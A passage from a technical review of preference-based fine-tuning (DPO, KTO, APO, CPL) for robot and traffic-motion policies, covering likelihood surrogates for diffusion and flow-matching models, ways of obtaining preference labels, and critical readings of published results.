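Here β absorbs the factor T and the weights λ_t. The loss falls when the policy predicts the noise more accurately than the reference on preferred actions and less accurately on rejected ones. Each pair requires four noise predictions.

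Lai and colleagues simplify the surrogate further, to a weighted difference of errors without the log σ. It is better to keep the log σ. Without it, the loss has no lower bound, because the error on a rejected action can grow indefinitely, and it lacks the gradient weighting that kept language models from degenerating in Rafailov and colleagues' tests.

In a derivation that starts from rewards for whole paths, dropping the gap amounts to replacing one set of paths with another. The loss is defined over the paths by which π itself would have reached the action, but Diffusion-DPO uses randomly noised copies instead. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes large estimation errors to this substitution. It reconstructs a path by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the finished sample, and reports that training on images converged more than twice as fast. Its claim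 to have removed the approximation error is too strong, because running the sampler backwards assumes that the predicted noise hardly changes from one step to the next.

Another remedy, from *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026), is to store the noise from which the model generated each sample, so at least one end of the path is known. A robotics developer could do this for actions sampled from the policy, but human demonstrations have no starting noise.

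### A test on folding clothes

Experiments on real robots provide some evidence on how well the surrogate works. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) trained two small robot arms to fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, each in three ways. For each of the nine tasks, one way was preferred, another supplied the rejected examples, and the third supplied 100 demonstrations for the reference policy. The preference data consisted of 60 preferred and 60 rejected demonstrations.

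The researchers compared DPO with three related methods, all based on the same differences in noise-prediction error. RPO compares each preferred example with every rejected one in the batch and gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each example, not pairs. RKO, the researchers' own method, adds RPO's similarity weights to KTO. The baseline was a diffusion policy trained by plain imitation on the 60 preferred demonstrations. Each policy folded each garment ten times and scored between 0 and 1 according to how many picks and places were correct.

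| Method | Mean score over nine tasks | Tasks with a higher score than plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Moletta and colleagues write that preference methods consistently outperform plain imitation, but DPO did not do so consistently in their own tests. The surrogate is unlikely to be the only reason, since KTO and RKO did better with the same one. The pairing is a likelier cause. The preferred and rejected demonstrations came from separate recordings, so each pair showed the cloth in two different states and the unknown constants Z(s) did not cancel. RPO favors similar images, which would reduce this problem, and KTO does not use pairs. This explanation fits the order of the scores, but the study did not test it.

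The scores also varied so much within a task that an average of ten runs is uncertain by roughly 0.1, about as much as RKO's average lead over plain imitation. The researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as a success and estimated the probability that RKO is really better at 87% for trousers and 70% for sleeves. Part of any lead may come from extra data, because the baseline wasn't trained on the rejected demonstrations or the 100 used for the reference. RKO did worst of all when it had only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser fold.

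Copying the study's formulas is not a safe way to reproduce it, because the KTO loss as printed has a sign error that would make the policy worse at the preferred folds. The code presumably differs. A quick check for any of these losses is whether the policy's error on preferred actions falls below the reference policy's early in training.

### Bottleneck diffusion models

A different solution is to build the network so that it outputs the density's height in the first place. Chen and colleagues replace the usual noise predictor, which outputs one number for each number in the action, with a network f that outputs a single number. They define the predicted noise as

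ε_μ(a_t|s,t) = −σ_t ∇f_μ(a_t|s,t)

where the gradient is with respect to the noisy action. The training loss stays the same. Since the best noise prediction is −σ_t times the gradient of the log-density, f and the log-density must have the same gradient everywhere, which means that they differ only by a constant:

f_μ(a_t|s,t) = log μ_t(a_t|s) + C(s,t)

They call this a bottleneck diffusion model, because everything about the action has to pass through one number.

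Suppose that in some state the log-density of a one-dimensional action is −a²/2 − 0.92, a bell curve centred on 0. The network may just as well learn −a²/2 + 7. Under either formula, the value at 0 exceeds the value at 1 by 0.5. The DPO loss for a pair becomes

L = −E log σ( β[f_π(a⁺_t) − f_μ(a⁺_t)] − β[f_π(a⁻_t) − f_μ(a⁻_t)] )

and the constants of both networks drop out. They do so only if both actions belong to the same state and carry the same level of noise, so pairs from separate recordings, as in the folding study, would cause trouble here too.

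At every denoising step, a bottleneck model needs a forward pass to compute f and a backward pass to get its gradient, whereas an ordinary diffusion policy predicts the noise in one forward pass. The extra pass makes the robot slower to act. Pretraining adds even more computation, because the loss contains a gradient with respect to the action, and the optimiser has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the network's weights. Chen and colleagues give no timings. Preference fine-tuning avoids this extra computation because its loss uses only the values of f. But a developer with an ordinary pretrained diffusion policy can't switch to this method without pretraining again.

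The densities are also less exact than the formula suggests. The formula assumes a perfectly trained network of unlimited capacity. Chen and colleagues also compare noisy actions using labels for the clean ones. They prove that the fine-tuned model converges to π* at zero noise, but its densities at higher noise levels are consistent with π* only when β = 1 and the number of actions compared at once goes to infinity, whereas DPO compares two. Producing an action requires the gradients at all those levels, so the robot's actions may deviate somewhat from π*.

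### Flow-matching policies

To train a flow-matching policy, a developer joins a random noise vector ε and a recorded action a by a straight line, a_t = (1 − t)ε + ta, and asks the network for the velocity along that line, a − ε. (The clock runs the other way from a diffusion policy's: t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the action.) The flow-matching loss for a single action is

ℓ_θ(s,a) = E ‖v_θ(a_t,t|s) − (a − ε)‖²

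averaged over flow times and noise vectors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, a method for correcting real robots with human interventions, use this loss in place of −log π(a|s). With ℓ_ref for the frozen reference, the implicit reward becomes

r(s,a) = (β/2)(ℓ_ref(s,a) − ℓ_θ(s,a))

An action that the policy has learned to reproduce better than the reference gets a positive reward.

Let β = 10, and let the reference have a loss of 0.20 on both actions in a pair. After some training, the policy has a loss of 0.18 on the preferred action and 0.26 on the rejected one. The rewards are 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 and 5 × (−0.06) = −0.3. The margin is 0.4, and the DPO loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513, down from 0.693 at the start. Three quarters of the margin comes from the policy's increased loss on the rejected action, which can become a problem if training continues.

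A value of β means little outside the implementation it was used in. Some implementations sum the squared error over all the numbers in an action chunk and others average it, so for a chunk of 70 numbers the results differ by a factor of 70. Moletta and colleagues used a β of 10 for DPO, while a study of flow-matching VLAs used 0.1.

*DEFLECT* (2026), which trains VLAs to cope with delays, relates the flow-matching loss to a variational bound. The gap between them depends on the network's weights, so it changes during training and does not cancel in the preference objective. Wu and colleagues less carefully describe the loss as equal to −log π(a|s) up to a constant, which would cancel and make the loss an exact substitute for −log π(a|s).

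An exactly solvable case shows how large the error can be. Suppose the correct actions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation S, and the network has learned the velocity field perfectly. The average flow-matching loss for an action that misses the centre by u is then (π/4)(u²/S + S), where π is the number 3.14, not the policy. The true negative log-likelihood is u²/(2S²) plus a constant. For an action that misses by two standard deviations, the flow-matching loss is therefore πS higher than for an action at the centre, while the true negative log-likelihood is 2 higher.

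| Movement | S | True gap in log-likelihood | Gap in flow-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose reach | 1 | 2 | 3.14 |
| Precise insertion | 0.1 | 2 | 0.31 |

The surrogate shrinks the gap tenfold for the precise insertion movement, so a single β can't correct both cases. The effective β is ten times lower for the insertion, which means the loss holds the policy less firmly to the reference where small errors matter most. This happens because the loss weights all flow times equally. Weighting each flow time by t/(1 − t) would give the correct gap of 2 in both rows, but these weights grow without limit as t approaches 1, which would make training noisy.

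### Token and flow policies under one protocol

*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) applies DPO to both token-based and flow-matching VLAs with the same training procedure. For OpenVLA, it uses the sum of token log-probabilities. For π₀.₅, a flow-matching successor to π₀, it uses the negative flow-matching error, averaged over four fixed flow times (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) with a small random shift at each training step. The policy and the reference receive the same noise, so differences between their errors do not come from different random draws.

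Averaging over several flow times before applying the sigmoid has an advantage over using a single random flow time. If single draws give a margin of 2.4 half the time and −1.6 otherwise, the average margin is still 0.4, but the average loss is 0.94, compared with 0.513 for a constant margin of 0.4, and half of the training steps treat a correctly ranked pair as wrongly ranked. Four flow times seem to be enough for loose movements. In the bell-curve example, with the noise fully averaged out, they give a gap in flow-matching loss that is within 1% of the exact value at S = 1 but about 25% too large at S = 0.1. Liu's claim that β absorbs the factor linking the error to the likelihood is less convincing, because that factor varies with the flow time while β is fixed.

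The surrogate takes little compute. On Liu's hardware, π₀.₅ took about 60 milliseconds to process the images and instruction and 220 milliseconds to run ten denoising steps. At that rate, scoring an action at four flow times should take about 150 milliseconds before any backward pass, roughly half the time needed to generate one.

Liu created about 200 preference pairs for each of four sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot manipulation. He reports that DPO raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 63% to 73%, and π₀.₅'s from 96.9% to 98.0%. Both gains depend on the choice of baseline.

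| Task set | OpenVLA, published | OpenVLA, Liu's re-run | OpenVLA after DPO | π₀.₅, published | π₀.₅, Liu's re-run | π₀.₅ after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7% | 72% | 74.7% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 88.4% | 56% | 76.0% | 98.2% | 98% | 98% |
| Goal | 79.2% | 70% | 78.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Long-horizon | 53.7% | 53% | 64.0% | 92.4% | 94% | 94% |

For π₀.₅, he compares his results after DPO with the published figures. His own re-run of the model before DPO had exactly the same success rates on all four task sets as the model after DPO. The experiment therefore shows that training on the surrogate did not damage an already near-perfect policy, but it gives no evidence of improvement. For OpenVLA, he compares his results after DPO with his re-run, which fell far short of the published results on three task sets. He attributes this gap to different token-sampling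 settings. After DPO, the model still scored below the published figures on those three.

*CrossVLA*, a single-author paper, uses one random seed for π₀.₅, 50 trials per task set and no real robot. One of its baselines is 53%, which is impossible with the reported 50 trials because each trial counts for two percentage points. A convincing test of the flow-matching surrogate would need a policy with more room to improve and a baseline from the same test run.

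The options compare as follows.

| Policy type | Quantity used for log π(a\|s) | Exact? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Sum of token log-probabilities | Yes, for the binned action | One forward pass per action and network |
| Diffusion, with Diffusion-DPO | Negative noise-prediction error | No: drops the gap in the variational bound | One noise prediction per action and network at each sampled noise level |
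| Bottleneck diffusion | Output of the scalar network f | Up to a constant that cancels, if training is perfect | One forward pass in fine-tuning; an extra differentiation in pretraining and at every denoising step |
| Flow-matching | Negative flow-matching error | No: the error varies with the precision of the movement | One velocity prediction per action, network and flow time; four flow times in *CrossVLA* |
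| Diffusion or flow-matching, via the differential equation | Log-likelihood integrated along the path | Yes, for the trained model, up to numerical error | About 700 derivatives for a chunk of 70 numbers and ten steps |

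## Obtaining preference labels for behaviour

Even when a developer can score actions, the loss still needs pairs of actions and a judgement on which is better. Pairs take little effort to generate with a language model, because sampling one answer leaves the prompt unchanged for the next. But a robot changes its surroundings as it acts. If it knocks over a mug, somebody has to put the mug back before the robot can try another grasp from the same position, and some changes, such as breaking the mug, can't be undone. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an average run took between 17 and 58 seconds, so a single label, which requires two runs and two resets, can take minutes.

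Judging motion is also slow. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, timed five people as they compared 500 pairs of simulated traffic scenes and picked the more realistic one. A comparison took 0.7 seconds with one road user in the scene, 4.9 seconds with ten and 42.1 seconds with 80. From these times they estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label the pairs in their main experiment. The estimate may be too low, because the scenes in that experiment last eight seconds and a person could not watch two of them in full in 0.7 seconds.

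The two difficulties don't always occur together. A traffic simulator can restart from the same scene any number of times, so only the judging is difficult. With a robot arm, it is often obvious which run went better, but it is hard to start two runs from the same state.

### Rewinding the robot

Wu and colleagues collect preference pairs when a robot makes a mistake or is about to make one. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding controllers watches the policy work.

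1. The operator chooses how far to rewind, and the robot returns to where it was just before the error began. The system saves the segment between that moment and the interruption as the rejected trajectory.
2. The headset displays the camera image from the chosen moment, and the operator rearranges the objects to match it.
3. The operator steers the robot through the correct movement from there, and the system saves this as the preferred trajectory.

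The robot's trajectory and the operator's correction share only their first state. Suppose the robot carries the mug towards the shelf too low, and the operator rewinds by four seconds. One second into the correction, the operator's path is already 2 cm above the robot's. The operator never went to the lower point, so the only action recorded there is the robot's bad one, and the only action recorded at the higher point is the operator's good one.

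Wu and colleagues fill this gap by constructing the preferred action geometrically. Their policy produces chunks of 50 steps, or one second of motion. For a state M on the rejected trajectory, they find the nearest point on the operator's trajectory and take the operator's next 50 steps from there. They replace the first 35 steps with a smooth curve that starts at M and joins the operator's path, and keep the last 15. This synthetic chunk becomes the preferred action, a⁺, and the 50 steps the robot actually took from M become a⁻. The curve does not depend on the direction in which the robot was moving at M, since that was part of the mistake.

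States in the last second before the interruption aren't used as starting points, because by then the robot may be touching something it shouldn't. A four-second rewind therefore yields about 150 pairs, and a rewind of less than a second yields none. For states on the operator's path, and for ordinary demonstrations, a⁺ and a⁻ are the same action, so the comparison has no effect. The policy then learns only from the other parts of the loss, which imitate the action and keep the policy near the reference.

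Nobody tests the synthetic chunks on a robot. Wu and colleagues argue that the chunks are safe because the hand moves only a few millimetres to a centimetre during the curve, so it stays in the narrow space between two paths the robot actually followed. They add that if a chunk ran into an obstacle, the fine-tuned policy would turn towards the operator's path before reaching it. The second argument holds only if the training has worked, though they saw no failures they could trace to the interpolation.

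The rule for finding the nearest point looks more fragile. It adds the difference in position, half the angle between the two orientations and 0.2 times the difference in gripper opening. If positions are in metres, a tilt of 6 degrees counts as much as 5 cm, so in a task that requires millimetre precision the choice of nearest point would depend mostly on orientation.

The method beat four alternatives on every task and needed few interventions. Operators collected 90 to 161 trajectory pairs per task over three rounds, each using the latest policy. However, each task had already required 298 to 773 demonstrations, and a person has to watch every run and decide when to interrupt it. In a survey of the operators, around 80% or more of the answers were favourable on whether the system was effortless, easy to learn and quick to respond. Only 56% agreed that resetting between trials, which isn't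 needed for text, was quick.

Rewinding also has limits that better equipment won't remove. It works only when a mistake can be physically undone, which is true of a misplaced mug but not of spilled coffee. An operator who matches a scene to an image by eye restores the state only roughly, so Z(s) does not fully cancel. The labels also cover only mistakes that make somebody intervene, so they would not have helped Moletta and colleagues, whose robot had to choose between several acceptable ways to fold a shirt.

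### Good and bad actions without pairs

*Human-Assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not use rewinding, and therefore does not produce pairs. An earlier version of the paper, *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (2025), describes the procedure in detail. An operator watches a fine-tuned OpenVLA policy and takes over with a kind of joystick when it gets into difficulty. The run then continues to the end, after which a program labels the policy's last ten actions before each takeover as bad and every other action as good, whether the person or the policy took it.

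The loss follows KTO, the method for unpaired labels that did well in the folding experiment. It compares each action's log-ratio with a baseline instead of with a second action:

r(s,a) = log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ), z = KL(π‖π_ref)

Training increases λ_D σ(r − z) for good actions and λ_U σ(z − r) for bad ones, where λ_D and λ_U are weights.

The three grasps show why this baseline makes sense. At the optimal policy π* with β = 1, the log-ratios for rim, body and handle are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and the KL divergence from the behaviour model is 0.32. Subtracting the divergence from each log-ratio gives −1.35, −0.35 and 0.65, which are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus the policy's average reward of 1.35. The log Z(s) term cancels without a second action, and "good" now means better than the policy's average in that state. The cancellation is exact only if z belongs to the same state as the action.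 Implementations of KTO commonly use one average for a whole batch, which makes it approximate.

Action Preference Optimization (APO), as the final version calls the method, adds a weighting scheme for token-based policies. Because token likelihoods ignore how close two bins are, Xia and colleagues convert the policy's predicted tokens back into a movement, measure its distance l from the recorded one, and divide by the sum of these distances over the batch to get w. The weights are

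λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D w), λ_U = exp(−β_U w)

With both coefficients at 5, a good action gets a weight of 0.86 if w = 0.4 and 0.39 if w = 0.1. A bad action gets 0.14 if w = 0.4 and 0.61 if w = 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on good actions that the policy still gets wrong and bad actions that it would still repeat. Anyone who copies the scheme should retune the coefficients for the batch size, because the values of w in a batch add up to 1. In a batch of eight, w averages 0.125, so with both coefficients at 1, a typical bad action would weigh about seven times as much as a typical good one.

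The simulated tests used 50 runs with interventions per task, and the real-robot task, fitting a square block onto a stick, used 20. The real-robot column below pools 20 trials in the original set-up with 60 in which the researchers changed the stick's position, the background or the stick's colour.

| Method | Simulation, mean of four tasks | Real robot, 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before this fine-tuning | 40.5% | 31% |
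| Imitation of demonstrations and runs with interventions | 39.0% | 28% |
| DPO with synthetic bad actions | 37.0% | – |
| Comparison of whole trajectories | 41.5% | 45% |
| KTO | 44.5% | – |
| APO | 48.0% | 56% |

(The paper prints 43.5% for KTO, but its four task results average 44.5%.)

The simulation results are weak evidence for APO's weighting scheme. All the task success rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task, and the mean of four such rates is uncertain by about 3.5 points. APO's lead over plain KTO is no larger than that, and nearly all of it comes from one task, making coffee. On the real robot, the gain of 25 points over the original policy is too large to be chance. In the original set-up alone, success rose from 65% to 85%.

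A separate simulated test measured the policy's success on three original tasks after it had been adapted to altered scenes. Adapting it with plain imitation reduced success from 39% to 31%, while APO raised it to 45%.

For the DPO row, Xia and colleagues created the bad action in each pair by adding random noise to the policy's predicted action, so both actions belong to the same state. This performed slightly worse than no fine-tuning. They attribute the result to the lack of real errors in the data, which is plausible. If a robot drops mugs because it has learned a bad grasp, teaching it to avoid random jitter does not change the grasp.

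APO saves time because operators don't rewind, but its labels are cruder. The real-robot demonstrations run at 20 actions a second, so the ten actions labelled bad before the operator takes over last half a second. If the robot tilted the mug during the grasp and the operator took over five seconds later, the program labels the tilted grasp as good and the last half-second as bad, even if the robot did nothing wrong in that half-second. Wu and colleagues' operators avoid this by choosing where the error began.

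### Ranking rollouts by their distance from a human record

At Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, Tian and Goel had the opposite problem. They could restart scenes easily, but collecting judgements would take years. Their model is small, with one million parameters. Given one second of history, it generates the next eight seconds of movement, token by token, for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Every scene in the training data also has a record of what the real road users did next.

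Tian and Goel's method, DPA-OMF, ranks the model's own samples. The more obvious approach is to treat each record as the preferred output and anything from the model as rejected.

1. For each training scene, draw 64 rollouts from the pretrained model.
2. Describe each road user at each time step by five features: whether it is in a collision, its distance from the edge of the road, its clearance from others, the effort of its controls and its speed. The weights are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.
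3. Compute the distance between each rollout and the human record in terms of these features.
4. Pair the 16 nearest rollouts with the 16 farthest, and discard the 32 in between.
5. Fine-tune the model with a version of the DPO loss that adds up the log-ratios over the whole rollout.

The distance in step 3 comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one heap of sand into the shape of another with the least work. Each of the T moments in a rollout carries 1/T of the sand, as does each moment in the record. For each road user i, the calculation looks for the cheapest plan μ:

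d = Σᵢ min over μ of Σₜ Σₜ′ c(φₜ, φₜ′) · μₜ,ₜ′

Here φₜ and φₜ′ are the weighted features at moment t of the rollout and moment t′ of the record, c is the straight-line distance between them, and μₜ,ₜ′ is the amount of sand that moves from one to the other.

For example, a real driver who slows down for a bump might have speeds of 10, 5, 10 and 10 metres per second, while a simulated driver who slows down one moment later has speeds of 10, 10, 5 and 10. Comparing the speeds moment by moment gives an average difference of 2.5, but optimal transport gives a distance of 0 because the same speeds occur equally often. This tolerance for small shifts in timing is useful, but the measure ignores order altogether, so a car that stops and a car that starts can also have a distance of 0 in speed. Only the other features can separate them.

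Tian and Goel measured realism with Waymo's public benchmark, which estimates how probable the real outcome is under 32 rollouts from the model. Displacement error is the distance between the recorded positions and those in the closest rollout, so lower is better.

| Training | Realism | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| DPA-OMF | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Imitating the 32 nearest rollouts | 0.723 | 1.428 |
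| Preferring the human record to every model sample | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| Preference pairs ranked by displacement error | 0.714 | 1.379 |

Most of the gain in realism came from staying on the road, as the map-compliance score rose from 0.815 to 0.867. Tian and Goel are generous in calling their results comparable to those of much larger models. Another model with three million parameters scored 0.747, and one with 102 million scored 0.761.

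Imitating only the best rollouts barely helped, although it used the same ranking as DPA-OMF. Good and bad rollouts come from the same model and are similar in most respects, so imitating the good ones also made the bad ones more likely. DPA-OMF made good rollouts more likely and bad ones less likely.

Preferring the human record to every sample failed for a different reason. Pretraining had already made the records much more likely than the samples, and fine-tuning mostly increased the records' likelihood further. The model could barely tell good samples from bad ones. It gave the higher likelihood to the better of two rollouts 52% of the time, compared with 84% with DPA-OMF. In a separate test, Tian and Goel trained a classifier to distinguish human records from model samples, then used it to rank pairs of samples. The classifier had learned to favour smooth paths. It scored a plausible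 scene with slightly zigzagging cars at 0.19 and a smooth one with cars stuck on the road at 0.88.

That finding raises a concern for the robot methods too. In Wu and colleagues' pairs, a⁺ comes from a smooth curve and a person's hand, while a⁻ comes from the policy. A policy could lower its loss by copying the style of the human movement without learning what made it correct. Their success on real robots suggests that this did not do much harm, but drawing both actions in a pair from the same source avoids the risk.

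The choice of distance largely determined what improved. Training on labels based on displacement error gave the lowest displacement error in the table but reduced realism. Training on labels based on the five features improved realism and slightly increased displacement error. The realism benchmark describes road users by the same five features. Tian and Goel stress that its calculation is different, but part of the gain may still come from training on what the test measures. The features don't include positions, so a car that turns right where the human driver turned left can count as close to the recorded behaviour, which may explain the increase in displacement error.

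Labels based on only some of the features could lower realism. Using collisions alone gave a realism score of 0.724, but progress alone gave 0.710 and comfort alone gave 0.705, both below the pretrained model's score.

Having too few labels could also make the fine-tuned model worse. With one pair for every two training scenes, the model moved away from the reference and became less realistic. With more pairs, the same KL divergence from the reference gave a better result, although realism eventually fell again if the model moved too far. Tian and Goel interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a model exploits the gaps in an incomplete signal. A modest number of human labels may therefore not be enough to replace the automatic ranking, though the number needed probably depends on how varied the situations are. Wu and colleagues managed with about a hundred interventions per task, but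 their robot repeated one task at one table and each intervention produced many pairs.

The ranking also yields 16 pairs for every scene, even on an empty road where all 64 rollouts are equally good, and more data won't fix this.

### Scoring samples with a world model

Like the traffic model, a robot policy can generate many samples from one state if the robot doesn't have to execute them. In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) take a state from a recorded demonstration, draw several action chunks from a VLA and rank them using two automatic scorers.

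The first scorer is a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will show after an action. It has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image, rather than the image itself. The score is the negative distance between the predicted embedding and that of a goal image from the demonstration. The goal can be the final frame, with the task complete, or a subgoal, which is the frame that followed once the demonstrator had carried out a chunk of the same length. The second scorer is the negative distance between the sampled chunk and the demonstrator's own. The two scores add up to

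R = R_goal + 0.5 · R_action

The two distances have different units, so the factor of 0.5 does not give the second scorer half the influence. The scorer whose values vary more between samples determines the label for most pairs. Suppose one chunk scores −0.40 from the world model and −0.5 from the second scorer, and another scores −0.42 and −0.1. The first chunk has the higher world-model score, but the weighted totals are −0.65 and −0.47, so the second chunk is labelled as preferred.

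Hung and colleagues fine-tuned the model with DPO on pairs from each scorer. The simulated results below use the model's flow-matching output and are averaged over picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The real-robot results use the model's token-based output and cover 13 tasks with ten trials each.

| Source of the labels | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
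| No preference training | 78% | 57% |
| World model, final goal | 76% | – |
| World model, subgoal | 79% | – |
| Distance to the demonstrated action | 81% | 58% |
| Final goal and distance | 83% | 62% |
| Subgoal and distance | 79% | 70% |

Each scorer worked poorly in some setting. When the scorer used only the final goal, success at moving one object near another fell from 79% to 74%. That task requires the robot to avoid obstacles, and an image of the finished scene doesn't show how the robot got there. Distance to the demonstration was the best single scorer in simulation but almost useless on the real robot, where many tasks involved unfamiliar objects. Hung and colleagues suggest that several movements can succeed in such cases, so penalising all but one adds noise. The same problem arises when there are two ways round an obstacle. If the demonstrator went left, the scorer ranks a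 clumsy left turn above a good right turn, and fine-tuning removes the right-hand route that pretraining was supposed to preserve.

The combination that did best in simulation was not the one that did best on the robot, so a developer would have had to test both on real hardware, which automatic scoring is meant to avoid. The gain from 57% to 70% is about twice its margin of error and is the best of three attempts, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. In a second set of simulated tests, with varied lighting, backgrounds and textures, all five kinds of label gave between 72% and 73%, compared with 71% without preference training.

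Labelling actions with a world model requires no operator or robot time, so the number of labels depends only on the available computing power. But the world model needs training data from suitable robots, and its prediction errors can make the labels wrong. If it predicts a firm grip on a mug that the robot would actually drop, it labels the action as good. The robot never performs the action, so nobody sees the mug fall and corrects the label.

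### Where the reward model has gone

Wu and colleagues describe their method as reward-free, and Tian and Goel write that theirs involves no reward learning. Unlike RLHF, none of the four methods scores fresh outputs during training. They differ in what determines the preference labels.

| Method | What decides the labels | Is any of it learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback (Wu and colleagues) | A person, and a geometric rule for the states in between | No |
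| APO (Xia and colleagues) | A person, and a rule that blames the last ten actions | No |
| DPA-OMF (Tian and Goel) | Distance to a human record in five features with chosen weights | No |
| NORA-1.5 (Hung and colleagues) | A world model, and distance to the demonstrated action | Yes, the world model |

The first two methods can fairly be described as working "without a reward model", but they still have to identify which actions were at fault. A person judges that a stretch of behaviour went wrong, and a program turns this judgement into labels for single actions, using a fixed rule in place of the usual value function.

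DPA-OMF has no trained reward model, but it does have a reward function, in which its designers weighted a collision ten times as heavily as an equal difference in speed. Tian and Goel acknowledge that the same transport distance could supply rewards for reinforcement learning, but they avoid this because solving the transport problem at every training step would take far more computation. NORA-1.5 does use reward models, as Hung and colleagues call their scorers, and they note that these would also work with reinforcement learning. A critic that labels actions by their Q-values also serves as a reward model.

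A scorer outside the training loop can be slow, because it runs only once per sample. It also scores only samples from the reference policy, so the policy can't get a high score for strange behaviour that emerges during training. However, the labels describe only the reference policy's behaviour, so new mistakes that appear during fine-tuning go unlabelled until someone collects another round.

Automatic labels also discard information that human labels contain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two grasps have rewards of 2.00 and 2.01, people choose the better one 50.25% of the time, and their disagreement keeps the implicit rewards close together. A fixed rule picks the grasp with 2.01 every time, as it would if the other grasp had a reward of 0. Because the label never varies, DPO keeps widening the gap between the implicit rewards, however little the difference matters, and no longer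 leads to π*. To avoid this, a developer can discard pairs with nearly equal scores, or choose the winner at random with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to it. Both methods depend on the scale of the scores, so someone has to decide how large a difference in clearance or embedding distance should count as a strong preference.

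## Training on comparisons between trajectories

People who watch a robot usually judge a whole attempt, or a few seconds of it, rather than a single motor command. DPO can use these judgements if each log-ratio is summed over all the actions being judged. But because a robot's actions change its surroundings, two segments may start in different states, and one may end better by chance. A single label for several hundred actions also doesn't show which action was responsible for it.

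### Summed reward and regret

Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people tend to choose the segment (a stretch of consecutive states and actions) with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people respond instead to regret, which is how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour from the same states.

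Their example is an agent on a grid that loses 1 point with every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two segments both start ten steps from the goal and last two steps. In one, the agent walks towards the goal and ends eight steps from it. In the other, the agent walks away from the goal and ends twelve steps from it. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so someone judging by summed reward would prefer neither.

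Regret compares each action with the best one available:

regret(τ) = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Here τ is the segment, and the star means that the values belong to an optimal policy. Each term is the advantage A*(sₜ,aₜ) with its sign reversed. If the next state follows with certainty from the action, the values in the middle of the segment cancel:

regret(τ) = V*(first state) − [ summed reward + V*(last state) ]

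The first segment has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 and the second has −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people would choose the first segment 98% of the time. Summed reward and regret can also predict opposite preferences. A car speeding towards a brick wall has not lost any reward yet, while a car that has just escaped the wall with a scrape has already been penalised for the scrape. The first car therefore has the higher summed reward, but the second has the lower regret.

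To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and usually paid 1 or 2 per step, depending on the road surface. After excluding workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

Each model's score was its average log loss on these choices. Guessing gives 0.69, summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. Regret is the better model, but it does not predict people well. Its loss corresponds to assigning a probability of about 57% to the answer people chose, compared with 54% for summed reward. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because people could also answer that the segments were equally good. Stronger evidence for regret is that, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people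 still tended to choose the segment that had improved the van's position more.

The workers had learned the reward for every kind of square, but nobody judging how a robot folds a shirt has comparable knowledge. Judging by regret also requires more knowledge than judging by summed reward, because the judge has to know roughly what the best move was. A person who can't fold a shirt may only notice that it ended up crumpled.

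The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions, so developers of language models never had to choose between the two models.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), turned the regret model into a loss for training the policy directly. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus for being unpredictable:

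maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − α log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The discount factor is γ, and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective is known:

π*(a|s) = exp( A*(s,a)/α ), and therefore A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

The rim, body and handle grasps have Q-values of 0, 1 and 2, so with α = 1 their probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The logarithms of these probabilities, −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, are the advantages. All three are negative because the bonus now counts toward the value of the state and raises it to 2.41, above the highest Q-value.

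Under the regret model, the probability that a person prefers τ⁺ to τ⁻ depends on the difference between their summed advantages. Replacing each advantage with α log π gives the loss:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) ) ]

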